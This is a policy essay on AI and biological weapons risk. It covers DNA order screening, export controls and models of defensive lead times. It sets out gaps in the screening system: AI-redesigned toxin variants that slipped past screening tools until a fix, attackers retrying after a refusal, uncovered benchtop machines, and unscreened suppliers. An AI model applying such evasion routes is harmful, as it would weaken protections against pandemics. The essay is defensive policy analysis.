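By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI did better on computer-based tasks than beginners with only the internet, and also beat experts.

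A laboratory study gave a different result. In the summer of 2025, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group.

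Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI having either doubled or halved a beginner's chances. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work, although the overall trend was not statistically significant.

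The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025. It is weaker evidence about December 2026, because those models are now more than a year old and newer ones can handle much longer tasks. The trial also didn't test people with laboratory training, who have the practical skills beginners lack and might gain more from good advice.

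### The Australia Group's export lists

Australia brought supplier countries together in 1985 to coordinate export controls, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and the group added biological items in the early 1990s. The Australia Group now has 42 member countries and the European Union. Its common lists cover dangerous human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins and some of their genetic material. They also cover equipment such as large fermenters, certain freeze-dryers and some automated DNA synthesisers.

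Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group has no legally binding rules, and its members tell each other when they refuse an export licence. China and Russia are not members of the Australia Group, but both have their own export controls.

In the 1980s Iraq bought anthrax and botulism bacteria from an American culture collection, with US export licences, and used such strains in its weapons programme. Because of the export lists, a similar buyer would now face much more scrutiny. But there is little public evidence on how many programmes the lists have stopped or delayed, and most of the listed pathogens also occur in nature.

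Export lists are less relevant to terrorists, who may not need to import anything. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but hurt nobody because it used a harmless vaccine strain. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, so export licensing would not have stopped the letters.

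Controls on equipment can also hinder defence, since a country that wants to make its own vaccines needs fermenters too. The controls depend on officials recognising what they find. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, notes that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

### How DNA order screening works

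Researchers who need a particular piece of DNA often order it from a company that makes it and ships it within days. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) compares these orders with more than 200 alternatives and calls them the best point to stop someone from engineering a pandemic virus. A DNA order can reveal much more about the buyer's intentions than an order for pipettes can, for example when the requested DNA is part of the smallpox virus.

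*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the checks. In a company that screens properly, an order goes through these steps:

1. The customer submits the sequence, along with their identity, institution and purpose.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It checks both the DNA and the protein it would produce, and flags close matches.
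3. The company checks that the institution is legitimate, that the customer is who they claim to be and that the stated purpose is plausible.
4. A specialist reviews flagged orders and can ask the customer for more information.
5. The company ships the order or refuses it. It can report a suspicious customer to the police, and it keeps records in case investigators need them later.

The software works well on ordinary sequences. The US standards agency NIST sent a blind test to the developers of several tools, and *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences.

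Most of the cost of screening comes from checking harmless customers. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Suppose one order in a million is malicious and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The company would have to check about 10,000 innocent customers for every attacker. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. At those rates, AI assistance would cut the cost of checking the 10,000 customers from about $140,000 to $12,000.

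### The proteins that screening missed

Similarity checks can miss a dangerous protein that doesn't resemble anything in the database. A Microsoft-led team tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025). The team used freely available AI software to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, producing more than 75,000 variants, all on a computer, and then checked whether screening tools would flag them.

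*‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants. After the developers updated their software, the tools caught 72 per cent on average. The 23 per cent is for a single tool, so it isn't directly comparable with that average. The 72 per cent probably understates the protection against real threats, because the updates were aimed at the variants most likely to work like the original protein.

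Nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. The team didn't make any of them, and Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that making them might breach treaties against biological weapons. He approved of the repair but asked what other weaknesses remain undiscovered.

The fix took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. That is slow compared with how quickly AI improves. But the team found the weakness before any known attacker did, told the companies in confidence and published only after the update was ready. The update also had to reach far fewer places than a browser update, which has to reach millions of computers. IFP counts about 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA.

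An export control on AI models would not have helped here, because the design software was already public. The team restricted access to its own data, and a non-profit organisation decides which researchers have a good reason to see it.

### Who has to screen

DNA order screening has been mostly voluntary for two decades. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen their orders, has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The share of companies that screen may be smaller. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) calls current screening uneven. IFP's authors say they had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

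On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy that will require federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with NIST-verified software. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

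The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. NIST will now test the software and the suppliers. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy exempts privately funded buyers and suppliers that serve only them. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of MIT considers the 50-nucleotide limit a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that synthesis isn't the only way to alter a pathogen. NIST also has a great deal of work to do and isn't guaranteed enough money for it.

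Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private customers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). DNA companies that already screen would gain from a law, because rivals that skip the checks can charge less. AI companies would also benefit, because the rule would put the work on another industry.

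About a quarter of gene-length DNA companies are in the United States, a third in China and 11 per cent in the European Union. The EU, Britain and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules can also influence companies abroad. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

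### Whether partial screening is enough

IFP argues that partial screening of DNA orders is useful even though an attacker needs only one careless supplier, because an attacker who can't tell which companies screen has to risk getting caught. In its model, screening has little benefit at low coverage, but the benefit grows rapidly once 50 to 60 per cent of companies screen. IFP's goal for 2030 is for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

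A simplified calculation shows why reporting matters. Suppose 80 per cent of companies screen orders, each of them catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones, and an attacker picks a company at random for each order. The chance that the first order is refused is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If the attacker can simply try again after a refusal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63 per cent. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance of success stays at 28 per cent.

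IFP warns against publishing lists of companies that screen. This advice is hard to reconcile with the new US policy, because scientists have to know which suppliers are certified. An attacker could probably find this out too, although a company without certification might still screen.

No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. This could be because screening deters people, the laboratory work is too hard or almost nobody has tried. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience thinks the number of people trying to misuse DNA orders "may be very close to zero". If he is right, screening has prevented little so far, and its value depends on whether AI increases that number.

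### A restriction run by an institution that can improve

DNA order screening closely resembles export licensing, because in both someone checks the item, the buyer and the intended use before a sale. But screening also applies to domestic sales, and it controls a physical product instead of an AI model.

DNA order screening is also a form of capacity-building, because its results depend on software, trained reviewers, shared databases and contacts with the police, all of which can improve. The 2025 update let companies catch more of the dangerous orders without a change in the law.

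The physical barrier could still weaken. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that export lists and DNA screening both rely on similarity to known agents, so an entirely new AI-designed protein might escape both. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening will help for many years but gradually become less effective for this reason.

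Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, are less confident about the timing. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and has promoted screening for years. They say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because there are new ways of assembling DNA, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening procedures unless companies update them. Sentinel is now also looking at contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. Benchtop machines are a particular gap, since Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing them.

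### Defences against any outbreak

Vaccines, treatments, protective equipment and disease monitoring help against an outbreak whether it comes from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal. For this reason, Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Most of these defences take longer to build than AI capabilities stay restricted:

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
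| Updating DNA screening tools after the Microsoft-led team found the weakness | 10 months |
| First authorisation of a widely tested COVID-19 vaccine after scientists published the virus's genome | About 11 months |
| Phasing in the 2026 US screening policy | About 11 months |
| Adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage in low-income countries | More than 2 years after the rollout began |

The cyber figure may not apply to biology. A model's release doesn't give anyone a finished weapon, so the laboratory work that remains gives defenders more time, though nobody can say how much. The vaccine figures also start from a different point, because scientists can't finish a vaccine against a new virus until they have seen it.

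COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly by historical standards, and the US government committed more than $10 billion to developing, making and buying them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to cut vaccine development time to 100 days and sought $3.5 billion for its five-year plan. AI could speed up the design stage, and researchers have already designed proteins that bind to influenza and coronaviruses. AI does less to shorten approval, manufacturing and distribution, which IFP expects to take years in some places even with AI-assisted research.

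Governments can shorten the wait for vaccines and drugs by working on them before an attack. Toner suggests a universal flu vaccine and drugs that work against many viruses. These are large projects with uncertain results, and delaying the spread of an AI model by several months would give time for only a small part of the work.

Protective equipment is a better use of a short delay because it already exists and doesn't have to match a particular virus. If a reusable respirator costs $30, ten million of them for health workers and other essential staff would cost $300 million, plus storage and fitting. A government could buy many of them in the time a restriction gains if manufacturers had the capacity. Workers would then have protection as soon as an outbreak began.

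Early detection makes the other defences more effective. If infections double every five days, a monitoring system that detects an outbreak 20 days sooner catches it four doublings earlier, at one sixteenth of the size. Hospitals then have more time to prepare, and health officials have far fewer contacts to trace. But a warning is of little use if a country has no tests, equipment or staff to respond with.

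Prevention is still needed alongside preparation for an attack. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In that simple model, screening that halves the chance of an attack and preparations that halve the deaths would together cut the expected harm by three quarters. In Britain, mandatory screening alone would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, according to a cost-benefit analysis that IFP cites. The net gain would be £150 million a year, which implies an annual cost of about £60 million. The estimate depends on how likely a pandemic from synthetic DNA is, and nobody has good data on that.

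## When export controls are most likely to help

DNA order screening and respirator stockpiles work well together, but export controls can hinder defensive programmes, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did.

### The cases side by side

Governments used both instruments against the spread of nuclear weapons, so that case has two rows.

| Case | Access | Capability | Security outcome | Main costs |
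|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls on China | Much less compute, despite smuggling and renting | Probably weaker models and fewer running copies | No public evidence of a weaker army | Lost sales, Chinese retaliation |
| The same controls, against hackers who use Chinese open-weight models | No effect once the weights are public | A lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, of which the controls explain an unknown part | Unknown | As above |
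| June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | Nobody could use Fable 5 for 18 days | Hardly any change, since other models could do the same tasks | No attack known to have failed because of it | Allied defenders lost access |
| Encryption controls | Weaker products for most users, but not for major powers | Agencies could still read much foreign traffic | Intelligence gains secret, ordinary users less safe | Lost business, weak code that lasted into 2015 |
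| Nuclear supplier controls | Some buyers lost their suppliers | Some programmes slowed or ended | Probably fewer nuclear states | Little lost trade, hard diplomacy |
| Nunn-Lugar programme | Less material for thieves to steal | Three countries gave up the warheads on their soil | The clearest gain of all the cases | More than $8 billion |
| Project Glasswing | A head start of under five months | Large companies fixed many flaws, volunteers few | No measured fall in attacks | Free model use, reviewers' and maintainers' time |
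| AI security institutes and patching deadlines | No change for attackers | US agencies repaired listed flaws faster | No clear fall in break-ins | Public budgets, emergency repairs |
| DNA order screening | Harder to buy dangerous sequences from firms that screen | Unknown | No known attempt to build a weapon this way | Checks on many harmless customers |

Export controls usually changed access to the controlled goods, but their effects on capability and security are smaller or harder to confirm. The effects of capacity-building on security are similarly hard to confirm. The Nunn-Lugar program looks better partly because people can count warheads leaving a country but not attacks that were prevented.

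### Seven conditions

The cases suggest seven conditions under which export controls are more likely to help. Eight cases are too few to test these conditions properly, so the conditions are best used as a guide to judgement.

Export controls are most likely to help when a technology depends on a physical bottleneck, such as enriched uranium or large numbers of chips. Nothing comparable limits the copying of PGP or an open-weight model. A physical bottleneck can ease, as it did when centrifuges made enrichment cheaper.

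Export controls are most likely to help when there are few suppliers and they act together. South Korea could not buy a reprocessing plant because France and Canada cooperated with the United States. Controls are weaker when buyers can go elsewhere, as they could with the Khan network. For AI, Chatham House recommends several layers of control, with limits on computing power, on what users can ask a model to do and on who can reach it through the cloud. All three together would be harder to get around than one. But if each country writes its own rules, gaps open between them.

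Export controls are more likely to help when the available substitutes are weak. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so a Chinese lab that loses American chips can't easily replace them. The order on Fable 5 did not meet this condition on its first day. Encryption controls met it for years, but gradually stopped doing so as foreign products improved.

Export controls are most likely to help when officials can detect evasion. Researchers could find Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia on satellite pictures, but nobody would spot an army unit buying three chips. Detection must also have consequences, because a DNA buyer who can try another company after a refusal is much more likely to succeed.

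Export controls are more likely to help when the danger depends on having frontier capabilities. This is the best argument for aiming chip controls at the training of China's most advanced models rather than at criminals. A risk that requires only a fixed level of capability is a bad target for export controls mainly when the controlled input quickly becomes unnecessary, as it does with AI. Supplier controls slowed some nuclear weapons programmes even though a country needs only a basic bomb to be dangerous, and a basic bomb still needs roughly as much uranium as it always did.

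**Export controls are most likely to help when defenders keep their access.** DNA screening lets legitimate researchers still buy what they need, and the chip controls leave most American and allied defenders well supplied. But the Anthropic order and the 40-bit encryption limit both hurt people the US government wanted to protect.

**Export controls are most likely to help when someone has a plan for the time gained.** The United States used South Korea's difficulty in finding suppliers to press it to give up its programme altogether. Mozilla had the staff to make good use of its early access to Mythos Preview, while many volunteer projects could not keep up with the reports they received. BIS can delay a sale but has no authority over hospital software, so somebody else has to plan how to use the delay.

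A control can meet some of these conditions and still achieve little. The June order applied to a single American supplier, which complied at once, but it achieved little because there was no bottleneck. The chip controls do well on the bottleneck, substitutes and defenders' access conditions when the target is China's frontier training, but not when it is a ransomware gang.

### How quickly a restriction wears off

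Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips delivered more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation. For image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

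Toner's argument depends on what Pilz and his co-authors call the "access effect", which lets more people reach a given level of performance. They also describe a "performance effect", which lets everyone do better with the same budget, so the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead and discover new capabilities first.

The halving time gives a rough idea of how long a chip control can delay a particular capability. Suppose the control leaves a developer with 1/k of the compute it would otherwise have had, and the compute needed for the capability halves every h months. The developer then reaches it later by

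delay = h × log₂(k)

If h is nine months, taking away half of the developer's compute delays it by nine months, and taking away three quarters delays it by 18. Each further nine months of delay requires halving the remaining compute. At the frontier, by contrast, the developer stays at a disadvantage for as long as the control lasts.

American labs have several times as much compute as Chinese labs, so this formula predicts a lag of well over a year. The measured lags are much shorter. The formula assumes that developers train their models without help, but Chinese labs can learn from published research and from other models' outputs. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance may also be falling faster for language models than it did for image recognition.

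### A simple model of exposure

For a fixed-capability risk, let W be the number of months before attackers have the capability, and D the number of months before defences are in place. The period of exposure is

exposure = D − W, or zero if D is smaller than W

The values of W and D below are assumptions, not estimates for any real threat. The last column shows the result if W and D are averages and the actual times vary.

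| Policy | W | D | Exposure in months | Average exposure if times vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 14 | 9 | 10.3 |
| Control that delays only attackers | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9.3 |
| Control that also delays defenders | 7 | 17 | 10 | 12.0 |
| Defensive programme | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Defensive programme and the harmless control | 7 | 9 | 2 | 5.1 |

As long as some exposure remains, a control helps only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. A control that delays attackers by two months and defenders by three is therefore worse than doing nothing. The defensive programme does best in this comparison because it saves five months, while the control saves only two. If those numbers were reversed, the control would do better.

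In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model of whether a developer should release an AI model. If the developer withholds it, both attackers and defenders look for substitutes, such as a foreign model. Sophisticated attackers can also steal the weights. Withholding gives these attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years.

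The developer may still have reason to withhold the model, because release also helps less skilled attackers who would never have found a substitute. Commey compared four policies, from permanent restriction to almost unrestricted release, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent restriction was best in 18 per cent of them. That figure was 2.5 per cent among the combinations where misuse by unskilled attackers was rarest and 38 per cent among those where it was most common. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions.

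Commey assumes that each side's chance of success stays constant, however long it has waited. Applying this to the exposure model gives the last column of the table. Attackers succeed first with probability D/(W + D), and defenders then need another D months on average, so the average exposure is D²/(W + D). This is higher than the simple figure in every row, because defenders finishing early in one case doesn't make up for their finishing late in another. Real projects are probably more predictable than this, since a team that has worked on a repair for a year is usually closer to finishing than when it started.

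The same assumption helps to judge schemes like Project Glasswing. If defenders need two years on average to deploy protection and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start works only 11 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited head start would barely raise that figure, because attackers can find a substitute before the public release.

### What determines how long defences take

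Software defenders have to find flaws and then patch them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models both steps and concludes that the slower one limits the defence. Defenders with a fixed budget can expect the fewest attacks if they balance the two steps. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that finding flaws becomes the bottleneck. But for open-source software under Glasswing, review and patching were the slow steps, so another model that finds flaws would do little to reduce D there.

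Some organisations may never put the defences in place. The "offence-defence balance" describes how much each side has to invest to win. Murphy and Stone point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that conclusions about this balance usually assume that defenders will invest. Good, cheap defences don't help a clinic that spends nothing on them.

Some dangers may have no good defence. Pilz and his co-authors give the example of a toxic agent designed with one AI model, for which even a somewhat better model can't easily find a cure. Restrictions are more attractive in such cases because no programme would reduce D. This is one reason to treat biology differently from hacking, where a patch can remove a weakness completely.

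### What the exposure model leaves out

The model measures months of exposure but leaves out the cost of removing them. If the harmless control cost $400 million and the defensive programme $600 million, each month of exposure removed would cost $200 million with the control and $120 million with the programme. Once exposure reaches zero, further delay has no value in this model, though it might be a sensible precaution if the dates are uncertain.

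It also treats each threat separately, counting only the first, which makes capacity-building look worse than it is. A hospital that learns to restore its systems from backups is better prepared for the next hacking model as well as this one. Officials have to keep renewing or extending export controls, because a control on one model does nothing about the next.

The model overstates the benefit of delay if organisations start preparing only after attacks begin. Suppose a control raises W from five months to seven, and every organisation starts preparing two months later as a result. D then rises from 14 to 16, so exposure is still nine months. The two extra months before attacks begin are worth something, but the nine months that follow may be more dangerous, because attackers could have better tools by then.

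The danger of each month of exposure also depends on the threat. Nine months of slightly more fraud is a nuisance, but a single day of exposure could be enough for someone to start a pandemic. Even a short delay can justify large sacrifices when the threat is a pandemic, provided that the delay stops the attacker.

### Measuring a lead

The risk from a rival's military power depends on how large the lead is and whether the leader can use it. The exposure model doesn't work here, because there is no date after which a country is safe from a stronger army.

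Let L be a country's lead in AI models, in months, U the time its armed forces need to put a new model to use, and V the time the rival's forces need. Its lead in the field is then

field lead = L + V − U

If the lead in models is seven months, but the leader's forces take 24 months to adopt a new model and the rival's take 20, the leader is only three months ahead in the field. These numbers are also assumptions. Jeffrey Ding's evidence on cloud computing suggests that China is slower to adopt new technology, which would make the American lead larger in practice, but armies may not adopt technology the way businesses do. For a small hacking unit, the adoption times U and V could both be close to zero, so the lead in models would matter almost immediately.

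A lead measured in months is also a poor guide to how much better the leader's model is at a particular job. Pilz and his co-authors note that handwriting recognition was so accurate by the early 2000s that further progress hardly mattered. If a military task has a similar ceiling, followers catch up even though the leader keeps spending more. In direct contests, however, such as a lawsuit or high-speed trading, a tiny advantage can decide the result. Some military uses are probably like these contests, while others, such as ordinary logistics, may be closer to handwriting recognition.

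A government could also use its lead to slow down and make its own models safer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long it could afford to do this. The rival progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to learn, so it catches up more slowly than the original lead suggests. In a simplified version of the model, the time to catch up is

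lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the rival's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If u is 4, the rival gets four fifths of its progress from the leader, and a six-month lead lasts about 12 months.

Gan then simulates policies that hold back the rival. Cutting the rival's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the time it needs to catch up, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Gan uses both as rough stand-ins for hardware restrictions. Halving the rate at which the rival learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. These cuts differ in size, but when Gan compares equal cuts of 10 per cent, each adds about 0.6 months. Protecting research from copying could therefore matter as much as restricting chips.

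Slowing a rival reduces risk mainly when the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer. In Gan's starting scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 29 per cent even if the leader pauses for 12 months. Slowing the growth of the rival's research capacity reduces this to about 28 per cent if the leader still pauses for 12 months, but to 24 per cent if it pauses for as long as its new lead allows. The scenario assumes that AI is extremely dangerous and largely automates its own research, so these percentages are not forecasts.

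### Whether a lead buys safety or speeds up a race

Anthropic expects a comfortable American lead to reduce the pressure on companies to skip safety tests. Formal models of technology races support this only under certain conditions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that profit from better AI but would both lose everything in a disaster. The risk grows as AI moves further ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible. A lead therefore makes a pause possible, but the leader pauses only if it fears a disaster enough. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

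The rival's behaviour matters too. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the two countries are only moderately hostile. This favours controls that keep a rival well behind without making it much more hostile. *Racing to the precipice*, an older model by Armstrong and colleagues, similarly finds that more hostility between competitors, or a larger number of them, can make a disaster more likely. Export controls might reduce the number of labs at the frontier while increasing the hostility between those that remain.

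Research is less clear on whether rivals should know how far ahead the leader is. *Racing to the precipice* finds that more information about competitors increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes it harder for companies to slow down together. The results may differ partly because competitors choose only once in the first model but can respond to each other in the second. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, finds that such information can either raise or lower the danger. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, which again favours a large and visible lead. But the paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win, and a small lead may be all that the chip controls can secure.

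In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe progress and faster, riskier progress. Participants who were behind tended to take more risks, and those who were ahead took fewer. Participants were also more likely to take a risk after their opponent had. If governments behave the same way, an export control that makes the leader more cautious could also make the follower more reckless.

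This is weak evidence about governments. The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, and the results about being ahead or behind come from later, exploratory analysis. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of that analysis but not in another.

A lead gained through chip controls could also make an agreement with the rival easier to enforce. Gan models a pause in which both countries agree to stop improving their models but either could secretly continue. A rival that is six months behind and has much less compute than the leader would need 12 months to catch up, while one with equal compute would need only 4.4 months. Deterring the stronger rival from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But Gan doesn't model any resentment that the controls cause, and Ding worries that they will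 make China less willing to cooperate.

Even a large lead over China wouldn't stop American companies from racing each other. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing labs go from automating software engineering for AI to surpassing human scientists in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint interests, they would take 69 months. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less than this rule, because its competitors would slow down only part of the way.

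In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) warns against the opposite policy of dropping safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that a country would give up lasting protection for a lead of a few months. For a lead to improve safety, a government would need rules that make its own companies use the extra time for safety work. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI.
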